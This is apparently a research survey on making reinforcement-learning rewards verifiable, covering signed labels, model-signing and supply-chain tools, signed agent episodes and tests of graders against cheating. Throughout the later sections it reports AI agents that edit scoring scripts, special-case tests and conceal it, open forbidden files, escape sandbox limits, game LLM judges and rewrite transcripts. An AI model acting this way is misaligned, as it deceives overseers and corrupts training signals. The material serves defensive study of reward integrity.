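*Scrybe* (2021), a system in which researchers sign each change to clinical-trial data, explicitly assumes that only the signatory knows the private key. Even if that holds, the signatory can sign something false. Kao writes that valid evidence can only come from honest executions, but the formal proof shows only that an attacker can't produce valid evidence for an event that the signer never processed. If an engineer feeds a false score to the signing program, the resulting evidence is still valid.

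Whether a key is authorised therefore depends on a list of approved keys and on whoever maintains it. A certificate log accepts only certificates it can trace to a trust anchor, an issuer on its approved list. A reward record would need a similar list for its labellers, graders and reward models, and anyone able to edit that list could authorise their own key.

Messaging services have the same problem, since the company that tells users which key belongs to which person could substitute a key of its own. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft standard, has operators put users' keys in an append-only log, so that people can check whether anyone has added a false key to their account. Such a log would suit labellers who check their own entries. It would be less useful for a grader, because the developer who adds a false grader key may be the only party that knows which keys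 are real.

What a signature on a human preference proves depends on who made it:

| Who signs | What the signature can show | Who could still falsify the label |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller | This person's key approved this choice between these answers | The labeller, or anyone with the labeller's key |
| The labelling company | The company delivered this label | The labeller, or the company before signing |
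| The developer | The label has not changed since the developer signed it | The labeller, the company, or the developer |

Labellers' signatures give the strongest evidence but are probably the hardest to manage, since many people would each need a key and a reason to protect it. A signature from the company supplying the labels is simpler and lets the developer hold that company to what it delivered. An outside auditor learns little from the developer's own signature, because an insider who changes a label may also be able to sign the new version.

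The right signer also depends on why the labels carry weight. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labellers who extend the designers' judgement, labellers whose choices serve as evidence, and labellers who have authority of their own. The developer can reasonably approve or correct the work of labellers who merely apply its standards, but if labellers have independent authority, a label that the developer corrected and signed is no longer theirs.

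### Stolen keys and old signatures

In May 2020, the certificate company DigiCert (2020) shut down one of its logs after finding that attackers might have obtained the log's signing key through flaws in a server-management tool. The company did not believe anyone had misused the key, but as a precaution it told certificate issuers to replace receipts the log had issued after 5 p.m. Mountain time on May 2.

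A cut-off like this needs reliable dates, because a thief can write any date into a forged record. Witnessed logs help. If independent witnesses signed a root before the theft, every record under that root existed by then, and the thief can't add records to it. Records not under such a root are doubtful, even if they carry an early date.

Revocation (withdrawing trust from a key) also has to reach everyone who checks signatures. Ferry and Valadon (2026), in *Private key leaks*, point out that a website remains vulnerable if it keeps using an exposed key, even with a newer certificate. With rewards, training may already have used the false scores by the time the key is revoked. Revocation stops new forgeries but does not undo the effect of those scores on the model's weights.

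A replay attack needs no stolen key, because the attacker reuses genuine signed data. A nonce can stop an attacker from reusing a score within one run, but only if the checker keeps track of which nonces have appeared. One design from Sigsum splits the log into shards that cover separate periods, so that nobody can resubmit an old entry in a later shard. A log operator can also replay an old version of the whole log. Valsorda found that the server in his first version could hide recent entries from monitors by showing them an outdated signed root. He fixed this by checking the time on the witnesses' signatures.

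### How close are signed human labels?

No published system appears to have labellers sign individual preferences and carry those signatures through to a trained reward model. The closest proposal is *TRUST* (2026), which describes a decentralised marketplace for AI services, including preference labels. Typically three to five people label each item, and they submit commitments before revealing their labels so that they can't copy one another. The system then records quality scores on a blockchain, and labellers with low scores lose part of a deposit. The design is at version 0.1, and a commitment alone doesn't identify who made the choice, which still depends on how the marketplace registers people.

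Medical imaging has a more modest approach that is easier to adopt. *VIDS* (2026), a standard for datasets of scans, pairs each annotation with a file that can record the annotator, their qualifications, the software, the date and the reviewer. The file must include at least the annotator's ID or name and either the date or the software. The standard keeps this minimum low so that reviewers can see what is missing and ask for more. But the minimum doesn't include a signature, and anyone who can edit an unsigned file could change the name along with the label.

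Signing at the moment of creation is more advanced for photographs than for labels. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how cameras that follow the C2PA standard sign each picture together with its time and location. A labelling program could sign each label in a similar way, but the signature would identify only the program or the account, not show whether the person using it had asked a chatbot which answer was better.

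*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that records of mixed human and AI work should state who made the final judgement and which stages were synthetic. It favours attestations that confirm a person's involvement without constant monitoring. It warns that if a platform controls these records, workers could lose their accumulated history when they leave. For preference labels, the labelling company is the obvious party to issue the signing keys, which would give it the same power over its workers.

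## Do existing machine-learning supply-chain tools cover reward data?

Several companies now sign the models they publish, and their tools would accept a preference dataset or a grader's source code with little change. But nobody designed them for scores produced during training, and no published deployment appears to sign any reward data.

The tools come from software security, where a product's supply chain means everything that goes into it and everyone who handles it. For a model, that includes datasets, code, earlier models and the hubs (public sites for sharing models) from which people download them. Users can't tell from a model's weights whether someone has tampered with them. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the machine-learning group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gave the example of Meta's Llama models in an interview for OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026). Several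 accounts on the hub Hugging Face offer them, but only one belongs to Meta. Security researchers set up the others to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who published a model.

### One signature for a folder of files

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes OMS, a shared format for signing models. The signing program hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest once. The signature goes into a separate file, leaving the model unchanged. A user checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

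If everything matches, somebody with the right key signed these files and nobody has changed them since. Google, whose security team helped write the software, says this guarantee holds only if nobody had compromised the training infrastructure. If an attacker flipped rewards during training, the developer would sign the resulting weights like any others, and the signature would be valid.

The format treats a model as a collection of files. Maruseac said that the same library could therefore sign datasets with almost no changes, once the field describing the contents no longer calls them a model. The same approach would work for a folder of preference pairs, or for a grader's code and test cases. But the manifest has one hash per file, or per large chunk of a file, so if somebody swapped the two answers in one comparison, the check would fail without showing which comparison had changed.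 A Merkle tree over the individual records would show it. The signature would also identify only the person or company that signed the folder, not the labellers.

### Signing without a key to look after

With OMS, a company can sign using its existing certificates, a bare key pair or Sigstore, a set of open-source tools and services for signing software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how signing with Sigstore works. A developer or automated training job first proves its identity through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one website confirm a user's identity to another. Sigstore then issues a certificate tied to that identity and valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log. The model ships with proof that the log contains them, so users can still check the signature after the certificate has expired.

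This removes the long-lived key that a thief could steal, but it adds the login provider and the certificate issuer to the parties that must be trusted. Anyone who takes over a developer's account can sign in that developer's name. The company can detect this misuse if it watches the log for signatures it doesn't recognise. Google writes that the log rules out split views, but that still depends on somebody comparing the log's signed roots.

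Sigstore could give a grader its own identity, separate from those of the engineers who maintain it. The volume of scores makes this difficult, because the process is designed for one short-lived certificate and one log entry per model, and a single training update can use thousands of scores.

### Signed statements about how an artifact was made

Showing which preferences a reward model learned from requires a signed statement about the training process, because a signature on the finished model doesn't include that information. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) summarises two frameworks for making such statements about ordinary software. With in-toto, each party signs a record of the step it carried out. The project's owner can specify who may perform each step and in what order, and a checker compares the records with that plan. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts)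 offers graded advice on protecting the build, the process that turns source code into a program. It also provides a format for recording how a build was carried out.

An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists artifacts and their hashes, and a predicate, which is a claim about them. A statement could record that a reward model with one hash came from a preference dataset with another hash. SLSA is harder to apply to machine learning, because machine-learning projects tend to have longer chains of development than ordinary software. According to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), a working group is studying how to apply SLSA and how far back along the chain a checker should go.

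*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends using these statements under what it calls the claimant model. Whoever produces an artifact signs claims about it, and each user decides whose claims to trust. For a reward model, an integrity claim would give the hash of its weights, a provenance claim would name the preference data and the training program, and a property claim might report that the model agrees with people on 74% of test pairs. Each claim includes the words "as attested by identity A".

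If A lied, the signature is still valid, and users can respond only by trusting A less in future. Even a true claim can mislead, since Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models also scored 74% on ordinary test pairs. A provenance claim can also state that a training run used certain rewards and no others, but users would have only the developer's word for it.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the lowest, a developer signs the model as a sealed package. At the next, each signature links to the signatures of whatever the model depends on. At the highest, developers publish structured statements that software can check automatically against a company's policies. A preference dataset would normally appear at the middle level, as something the model depends on.

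Such links are useful after an incident. Maruseac described how GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that collects signed statements, could list every model that needs retraining when a dataset goes out of date. The same search could find every reward model trained on a preference dataset later found to be poisoned.

### What companies sign today

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each model just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, has a "Signed" badge. Its signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but does not cover the rewards Meta used. Users following NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from the same service as the model and the signature. Anyone who fetches all three at once has to trust that service,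 but someone who already has a copy of the certificate could notice if it were replaced.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models. It signed each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. By July 2026, Maruseac was describing signing as part of Kaggle's upload software, with a check on Kaggle's side. The signature identifies the uploader's account, which may not belong to the people who trained the model.

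Maruseac cited NVIDIA and Kaggle as examples of hubs that had adopted signing. His examples did not include Hugging Face, although Sigstore had named it as a possible place to integrate the software. OpenSSF also reports that IBM and the model developer Cohere have adopted model signing.

Support for datasets is less advanced than the specification might suggest. Maruseac and colleagues listed datasets among the files that one OMS signature can cover, but in July 2026 he still described signing datasets as a plan. Version 2 of the format is also meant to gather all the signed statements about a model into one file, because a model that goes through many stages could otherwise come with tens of signature files. The group first thought of putting one signed statement on each line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could then delete a line, which is the completeness problem. A list of separately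 signed rewards would have the same weakness, with thousands of lines for each update.

### Systems that record training as it happens

Research prototypes cover more of the process. Atlas, from Intel Labs, hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage of a model's development, such as data preparation or training. Each stage runs inside a trusted execution environment, which signs a record of the stage with a key generated there. Each record includes the hashes of its inputs' records, so a checker can trace a finished model back stage by stage. Atlas stores the records in a log that extends Rekor, the software behind Sigstore's log.

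In preliminary tests, training took less than 8% longer with Atlas. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it on two fine-tuning jobs, one of which trained a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Each training example contained a query, a good match and a bad match. A preference comparison has almost the same form, with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, so Atlas could probably record a preference dataset without much adaptation.

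Neither job used reinforcement learning, though. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that the system is secure but don't report any attempt to break it. They also found gaps in hardware attestation for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training. They left training across several machines, which the *INTELLECT-3* run relied on, to future work.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that produces an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of what went into a model. Developers upload a dataset, a starting model and their settings. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the inventory with its own key. Because the platform does the training and writes the record, a developer can't train on one dataset and name another.

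Producing the inventory took about 0.4 seconds, whether training made 5 passes through the data or 100. This was 3% of the training time for a 13-second job and less than 0.2% for one that took nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on a machine with one consumer graphics card, and hashing would take longer for larger files.

The platform's main drawback is that developers can't run their own code on it, because that code could falsify the record from inside. They can use only pre-approved workflows, which so far cover classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers) in TensorFlow. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and for programming tasks it also has to run code that the model writes. The platform could support this only if its operators first built the grader and the training loop into an approved workflow. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that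 a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass all the checks.

What should a developer have to disclose about a training run? Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose signed statements on six subjects:

- the datasets, with their versions and how the run sampled from them;
- the training scripts and configuration;
- the software environment;
- settings such as the learning rate and random seeds;
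- the type of chip and its drivers;
- the run's start and end times, a checksum of its logs, and hashes of its outputs.

The list doesn't mention rewards, reward models or graders. A preference dataset would fit under datasets, and a grader's code would fit under training scripts if the developer keeps the two together. The checksum of the logs is the closest any of these systems comes to covering scores created during training. If the trainer writes every score to its log, the checksum will expose later edits, but not scores that were already false when logged. If the log holds only average rewards, the checksum can't be used to verify individual ones.

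Tan and colleagues propose a program, called a promotion gate, that checks these statements before an artifact enters a trusted system. The gate would allow the artifact, block it, or quarantine it if the evidence was insufficient. A developer could use the gate to keep an unsigned reward model out of a training run. The work is a position paper, and they have not yet measured how much delay the gate would cause.

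### Checking data as it loads

Checking a file only when it arrives doesn't protect it from somebody inside the company. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) argues for checking files every time a program uses them, citing an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. These checks can be slow. Hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Sentry hashes files on the GPU as they load, and the fastest of its main methods was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and the hash function.

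Datasets pose another problem, because training programs shuffle them and an ordinary hash depends on the order of the data. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which hashes each example separately and adds up the results:

total = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ) mod q

The function h turns an example into a row of numbers, and "mod q" means taking the remainder after division by q. If q is 10 and three examples have the hashes 5, 9 and 4, the total is 8 regardless of the order in which they are added. The data's provider signs the total, and Sentry computes its own total as the examples load.

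Gan and Ghodsi tested this on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. The check took 5% to 15% of the time needed to load and prepare the data, depending on the dataset and how many examples were loaded at once. On an ordinary processor, hashing and signature checks took 41% of that time for images and 76% for text.

Sentry can also keep a separate total for each provider in a mixed dataset. Going from 1 provider to 128 made the check take only 15% longer, and verifying all 128 signatures took 128 milliseconds. A developer that buys preference data from several labelling companies would need something like this to hold each company accountable for the data it delivered.

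Two details limit its use for preferences. The total is complete only after the last example has loaded, so the model may already have trained on a false example by the time the check fails. Gan and Ghodsi also say the hash covers an example's raw data, which they list separately from its label, but they don't say whether it also covers the label. If it doesn't, somebody could swap "chosen" and "rejected" without changing the total, unless the dataset records the preference by the order of the two answers.

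### Where reward data would fit

The table shows what each published design could cover, which in every case is more than anyone has reported doing with it.

| Tool | Preference dataset | Grader's code | Scores created during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | yes, as a folder of files | yes, as a folder of files | only once somebody saves them to a file |
| in-toto and SLSA | yes, as an input to a step | yes, as an input to a step | only as a step's output file |
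| Atlas | yes, as a hashed input | probably, as part of the training software | no record described |
| *Attesting LLM Pipelines* | yes, under datasets | if kept with the training scripts | only through the checksum of the logs |
| AIBoMGen | not with its present workflows | no | no |
| Sentry | yes, though perhaps not the labels | no | no |

Existing supply-chain tools can cover preference datasets and grader code because these files are finished before training starts. A developer can sign them once, and the training program can check them before it begins. Scores don't exist until the model has produced a rollout, so there is nothing to sign in advance and no known total to compare them with. A developer could save the scores to a file after each update and sign it, but the signature would protect them only from then on. If somebody changed a score in the queue before the file was saved,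 the developer would sign the false score along with the rest.

Signing a grader also means signing its reference answers and any second model it consults. The *INTELLECT-3* mathematics grader, for example, consulted a second model. Even a signature that covered every part would show only what the grader consisted of, not that the training run used it.

### What governments advise

Government advice is more explicit about preference data than any of the tools. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the cyber security agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends digital signatures for datasets used in training, fine-tuning, alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The agencies want the original data signed, and each revision signed by whoever makes it. They also recommend a signed, append-only record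 of changes, so that no single party can alter the data undetected. They accept that organisations may sometimes need to delete old material, which an append-only record makes awkward.

The signatures should be quantum-resistant, meaning that a future quantum computer could not forge them. Sentry signs with ECDSA, a common method that a large enough quantum computer could break.

For a preference dataset, following this advice would mean signing the labels when they arrive and having engineers sign any corrections they make. The advice is harder to apply to a grader's scores, which don't belong to any dataset until somebody collects them. No standard for signing such scores appears to exist. A search may turn up the Reilly Sentinel Protocol, but it is an individual internet draft without standards status.

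Agencies from eight countries issued further guidance in March 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) advises organisations to require an AI bill of materials or equivalent documentation from their suppliers. It also warns that hashes and signatures only show whether data still matches what its source published, and can't reveal changes made before publication.

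## Can the evidence behind a reward be signed where the agent cannot reach it?

When a model works as an agent, it can alter most of the evidence behind its reward. It edits the files that the tests run on and writes the report on what it did. In many deployments it can also write to the stored transcript of its own session. If a developer signs the score afterwards, the agent may already have influenced it.

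The simplest defence is to keep the grader out of the agent's workspace. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with a scoring script they could edit. Agents with no instruction to cheat tried to change the script in about half of their episodes. Scoring with an untouched copy made those edits useless, but a scripted attacker could still use the test data during training. Blocking access to the test data alone stopped that attack but left the scoring script exposed. The two defences together stopped every scripted attack in 240 episodes. Scoring with the untouched copy raised the median running time by 25% to 31%. The agents ran on small, dated models, so their rate of tampering is weak evidence about current ones.

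A grader of this kind can check only what the agent leaves behind, but many instructions are about how to do the work, such as which files to leave alone. To reward an agent for following them, the grader needs a record of the whole episode that the agent can't write to.

### One episode, from first command to reward

*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, November 2026) describes a way to make such a record. In one of its tasks, a service's key (a password that programs use) has leaked. The agent must create a new key, move every program that uses the old one to it, check that each still works, revoke the old key and write a short report. It must stay out of a file and a folder that hold other services' secrets, and the new key must never appear in its commands or their output.

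The agent works in its own container and has three tools, which run a command, write a file and end the episode. Several components record what it does:

- A program called the harness runs the agent's commands. It registers each command with the signer beforehand and adds the result afterwards, including the output the agent saw and a hash of every file in the workspace.
- Requests to the outside world go to a "door" that forwards nothing. The door signs a record of each attempt, then returns a prepared answer or a refusal. A packet filter blocks other routes out.
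- A sensor watches the off-limits files and reports whenever the operating system's kernel registers that something has opened one. The door has each report signed before acknowledging it.
- The simulated cloud service that issues the keys runs in a separate container and logs every request it receives.

The signer and its key are in another container, on a network the agent isn't connected to. The signer records every command and refuses none, because a refusal would change the task.

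When the episode ends, the harness adds the final state of the workspace and the cloud service, and exports everything as one signed bundle. The grader runs with no network access and reads only the bundle and a file listing the keys to trust. If the bundle fails verification or has a gap, the reward is 0. Otherwise the grader computes seven parts, each 0 or 1, which cover:

1. replacing the leaked key;
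2. moving every program that used it;
3. avoiding an outage;
4. leaving other services alone;
5. staying out of the off-limits files;
6. keeping secrets contained;
7. reporting truthfully.

The reward is 1 only if every part is 1.

Anyone who has the bundle can run the grader again and should get the same score. A match is strong evidence for computation and binding, two of the six claims, because the score follows from the record of this episode and no other. Completeness holds only within an episode. A missing command would show up as a gap, but a developer could discard a whole bundle without leaving a trace in the others. The bundle also can't show which rewards the trainer used.

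### Effects instead of words

Ghosh's grader checks the effects of an agent's commands, such as a kernel event or a change in the cloud service. It never reads the agent's transcript or searches commands for forbidden phrases. Opening a file produces the same kernel event however the agent words the command.

Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 each attempted the key task eight times, and the agent opened the off-limits file in 11 of the 24 episodes (seven for Haiku, three for Sonnet and one for Opus). The agents had usually seen the file earlier and avoided it. Later, often as a last check, they searched the whole project for leftover copies of the old key, using a command that didn't name the off-limits file but opened every file. Some agents filtered the off-limits file out of the results, but only after the search had opened it.

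Ten of those 11 episodes met all the other requirements. A grader that checked only the final state would have given them full reward, and training on that reward would have reinforced the search.

Ghosh then added a paragraph to the instructions, just before the part about the report. It repeated the restriction, listed the files the agent could search, and said that filtering the output did not make a search acceptable. With this paragraph, no agent opened the file in 24 episodes, and the number of fully successful episodes rose from 11 to 23. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001), though the samples are too small to be sure for Sonnet and Opus separately. The experiment can't show whether the reminder's position or its wording made the difference.

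Fixed rules cannot detect intent. An earlier study, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), tested Claude models on programming tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. The models cheated 55 times, always by writing code that made an exception for the impossible test. Fixed rules applied to the host's record caught 27 of the 55, while a language model acting as judge caught them all. Each method also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs.

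The judge did just as well when it read only the agent's final report, because the agents admitted the exception every time they were asked. When they weren't asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases. An agent trained to hide its cheating might not admit the exception even when asked.

The signed record was more useful for events that left no trace in the final files. In three runs, Sonnet altered an impossible test, ran the altered version and then restored the original. Ghosh also scripted an agent to rewrite its own transcript, which hid two actions from a simple keyword judge reading that copy. The signed record kept both actions, and deleting their entries from the bundle made verification fail. Sonnet never touched its transcript in 40 runs, so the demonstration shows only that the attack is possible. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the signed record, and that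 rules applied to the record can't replace the judge.

*Signed RL Environments* nevertheless uses no judge. In its programming task, the grader runs the agent's code on hidden test cases to catch such exceptions. Ghosh admits that the hidden cases don't cover one of them, so it would still get through.

### Testing a grader before anyone trains on it

If a grader misreads the evidence, signing the evidence doesn't help. Ghosh therefore requires every grader to pass a release gate. Two honest solutions that use different methods must score 1, and a set of scripted cheats must score 0. The scripts run through the same harness as a model would. Most of them do the whole job honestly and add a single cheat, so that nothing else can explain the zero. The released tasks have 40 scripted cheats between them:

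| Kind of cheat | Scripts |
|---|---|
| False or unsupported report | 8 |
| Faked test evidence | 6 |
| Changing or probing what the grader relies on | 6 |
| Breaking a limit on access | 5 |
| Moving a secret somewhere it shouldn't be | 5 |
| Evasive report | 4 |
| Plausible but wrong work | 4 |
| Looking for the answer elsewhere | 2 |

All 40 score 0 in the released versions, partly because Ghosh kept fixing the graders until they did. Trial runs and a hostile review found holes that the first scripts had missed, including a way to hide the new key and still earn full reward. They also found honest work that scored 0. Each new cheat became another script or an automated test, and the task got a new version number.

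Other developers test their graders in similar ways. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks, requires scripted reference agents to score 1 and agents that read nothing to solve no more than 25% of the tasks. One public set of tasks defeats the purpose of the test, because a deliberately careless agent that makes two mistakes still scores 80%. For *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), independent testers attacked a grader that its developers considered finished and found six faults, of which four let wrong work pass and two rejected correct work.

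Handwritten scripts cover only the cheats somebody has thought of. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for cheats. One language model tries to pass without doing the task, a second patches the grader, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the patch hasn't made it impossible. The loop repeats until the first model stops finding cheats or the budget runs out.

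In an initial test, models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks (16%) without seeing the grader's code. On KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips, the loop cut the success rate of publicly known cheats from 62% to 0%. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, it cut the rate only from 50% to 39%. When a stronger model had to find its own cheats on those 77 tasks, its success rate fell from 39% to 17%. The KernelBench tasks share a single grader, so a fix for one protects all of them, whereas Terminal Bench tasks have separate tests. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) runs a similar loop but first moves the grader out of the agent's environment. An attack must then work through the files the agent submits or the way the grader checks them.

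Automatic repairs can also do damage. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the third model with one fixed solution to save money, the patches blocked a legitimate programming method, and nothing in the loop detected the error. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models failed on the known correct solution, so a grader using those tests would penalize correct answers.

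None of this shows how well a grader will resist cheating during training. Ghosh reports 127 episodes in which Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that a grader would have rewarded. The episodes covered eight tasks, only one of them public, and did not include the key task. Even if all 127 were independent, the true rate of cheating could still be about 2%. With 4,096 rollouts per update, as in the *INTELLECT-3* run, a cheat that rare would be rewarded dozens of times in each update.

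Nobody has reported training a model against Ghosh's graders, and Ghosh warns that such a model might find weaknesses that ordinary episodes don't reveal. *Gaia2* (2026) describes this happening with another grader. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to fill its answers with complicated text that led the language model judging them to pass wrong answers. The developers stopped it by adding a check on style.

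The method has other limits. The sensor monitors only files named in advance. The scan for secrets would miss encrypted secrets, and it covers the workspace but not temporary files elsewhere in the container. The grader checks only fixed lines of the agent's report, so the rest of the report could be false. The comparisons between models are based on only eight episodes each.

Ghosh's company, Cygnux Labs, also has a commercial interest in the method. It has published three of its 21 tasks and licenses the other 18 to companies, though researchers can request them for non-commercial use. Keeping tasks private stops models from training on them but makes most of the 127 episodes hard for outsiders to check.

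### A formal model of the path from task to score

Some systems collect evidence outside the agent's reach but do not focus on signatures. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) logs tool calls, messages and changes of state, and checks them only after the run, against rules the agent never sees. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, September 2026) goes further and models the whole path that leads to a score. It is meant for benchmarks, but a training environment has the same stages: setup, the agent's work, the handover of its results, grading, collection of the score, and release of logs or feedback.

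At each stage, the model tracks a few facts, such as which hidden files the agent has seen and which program supplied the score. Zheng and colleagues wrote it in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that software can explore all their possible states. The software confirmed that safe configurations never reach a forbidden state and that an honest agent can still finish. When a protection was removed, the software found an example of an attack. These checks verify the model's logic, but somebody still has to show that the real containers and permissions behave as the model assumes.

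The model has seven integrity dimensions. The last column of the table shows the effect of running the grader in a separate environment, the most effective isolation measure examined.

| Dimension | What it requires | Effect of a separate grader environment |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can't see hidden tests or answers | removes most exposure |
| Authority | The agent can't control anything that belongs to the grader | removes most exposure |
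| Handoff | Only declared results pass from the agent to the grader | removes most exposure |
| Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted grader's output | removes most exposure |
| Failure handling | A crash or a skipped test never counts as a pass | none |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files don't leak into later runs | some |
| Semantic adequacy | The accepted result means what the task intended | none |

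For the first four dimensions, a separate environment closed the routes agents had used in 82% to 95% of affected tasks. On its own, hiding the grader's files until grading begins achieved most of the gain on observation. Blocking network access removed only 2% of exposure, because most of the cheats in the study were local.

Isolation can't fix failure handling, because a grader that treats a crash as a pass will do so wherever it runs. It can't ensure semantic adequacy either, for a similar reason. In one task, an agent found the hidden answers in a public copy of the benchmark and submitted them in the correct format, and the isolated grader scored the file correctly. Rewards that measure a task badly raise the same problem without any cheating. In a theorem-proving task, the submission itself switched off part of the proof checker. Isolation couldn't block this attack because the grader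 had to accept submissions.

### Telling a risky task from a dishonest run

A task can have a vulnerability that a particular agent never exploits. Before a run, BenchShield looks for possible routes from the agent to the score. During the run, it records which ones the agent takes. It reports one of four results: the run was clean, a vulnerability existed but there is no evidence the agent exploited it, the agent used or attempted a forbidden route, or the evidence was insufficient. Language models help with questions of meaning, such as whether a submitted file was copied from the answers. They can flag a run but can't alter the recorded events.

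Zheng and colleagues tested this on 60 tasks where inspecting the files in advance couldn't settle the question. They planned three runs of each task: the reference solution, an honest attempt with a hole present, and a replay of a known cheat. Of the 180 runs, 144 could start. BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 of them and was right 96% of the time, or 84% if the 18 undecided runs count as failures. It called none of the 60 cheating runs clean. It identified 50, left 8 undecided, and reported 2 as having a hole that the agent hadn't used. It also wrongly flagged 3 of the 50 honest runs on tasks with a hole as cheating.

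A language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the final result was right 36% of the time, which is less accurate than chance. It missed 65% of the cheats and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. This comparison overstates the advantage of infrastructure records for two reasons. The 36% comes from a separate sample of 40 trajectories (records of whole runs), not from the 144 runs. The people who labelled the trajectories could also consult the grader's code and output, so some correct labels depended on evidence the model never saw.

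Other experiments with transcripts had much better results. In *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored transcripts for signs of cheating. Its AUC was 0.97, meaning that a random cheating run scored higher than a random honest one 97% of the time. With the agent's written reasoning removed, the AUC fell to 0.92. The judge in *Truthgate* caught every cheat. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the best model scored 63% when it could compare several runs and 45% when it couldn't. It also cites a finding that monitors miss subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. How well cheating can be detected from transcripts seems to depend on how obvious it is and how much harmless text surrounds it.

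BenchShield's fullest analysis costs $5 to $10 per run, mostly for the language models. That is affordable for a benchmark, but with 4,096 rollouts per update, it would add more than $20,000 to the cost of each update. The structural check needs no language model and takes less than two minutes.

### Why 69% is not a rate of cheating

Three reviewers examined each of the 456 trajectories in the BenchShield study, and 314 of them, or 69%, received a final label of cheating. Zheng and colleagues started from more than 31,000 public runs and kept a small set with complete records, including both spontaneous and requested cheats. The 69% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents cheat in general.

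The sample consisted of 55 trajectories selected from 23,648 runs of the SkillsBench benchmark and 18 selected from 7,834 runs of ClawsBench. Cheating occurred in 62 of these 73 trajectories, which would be 0.2% of all runs if none of the others involved cheating. Nobody labelled the other runs, so the true rate is unknown.

The remaining 383 trajectories came from checks that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3 ran on its tasks. According to Terminal-Bench, reviewers try each proposed task with an ordinary agent, a reference solution and an agent meant to cheat. A collection of such checks will naturally contain a lot of cheating.

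The set is more informative about how cheating happens. Agents typically did a good deal of legitimate work before trying to cheat. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Checking the files at the start would miss this cheating, and checking the final answer might miss it too.

### Who still has to be trusted

Both systems assume the agent stays inside its container. In Ghosh's environments, the file sensor runs in the agent's container with administrator rights that the agent doesn't have. One of the scripted cheats tries to disable the sensor and fails, but an agent that gained those rights could presumably succeed. BenchShield trusts the host machine, operating system, container software and its own recording components.

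A run of SkillsBench shows how that assumption can fail. The agent discovered that the service managing its sandbox accepted requests from inside the sandbox, and used that service to put a file in a folder it had no permission to change. The grader rejected the file, so the agent gained nothing. None of the task's files mentioned the service, so nobody could have found the vulnerability by reviewing them. Zheng and colleagues point out that every benchmark using the same sandbox set-up has the same vulnerability.

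The signed record protects against the agent but not against whoever runs the signer. In Ghosh's system, the person who runs the environment also generates the signing keys and the list of keys that the grader trusts. As with any signed record, whoever holds the keys can sign something false, such as an invented episode with any reward. The bundles also don't prove that the signing key stayed out of the agent's reach. On that point, Ghosh writes, "a third party has our word for it".

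## Can a trainer trust rollouts and rewards from machines it does not control?

Generating rollouts usually takes more computing power than learning from them, so it is an attractive job to give to other people's machines. Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model released in May 2025, in mathematics and programming. Anyone could join, and four consumer graphics cards were enough to contribute. The paper *INTELLECT-2* reports that the volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation in the two main training runs as the trusted machines that updated the weights.

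Each volunteer's machine, or worker, downloaded the latest weights, attempted a set of tasks and uploaded a file of rollouts. Trusted validators accepted or rejected each file, and the trainer read only the accepted ones. Volunteers had a reason to cheat, because running a smaller model would have earned the same credit for less electricity.

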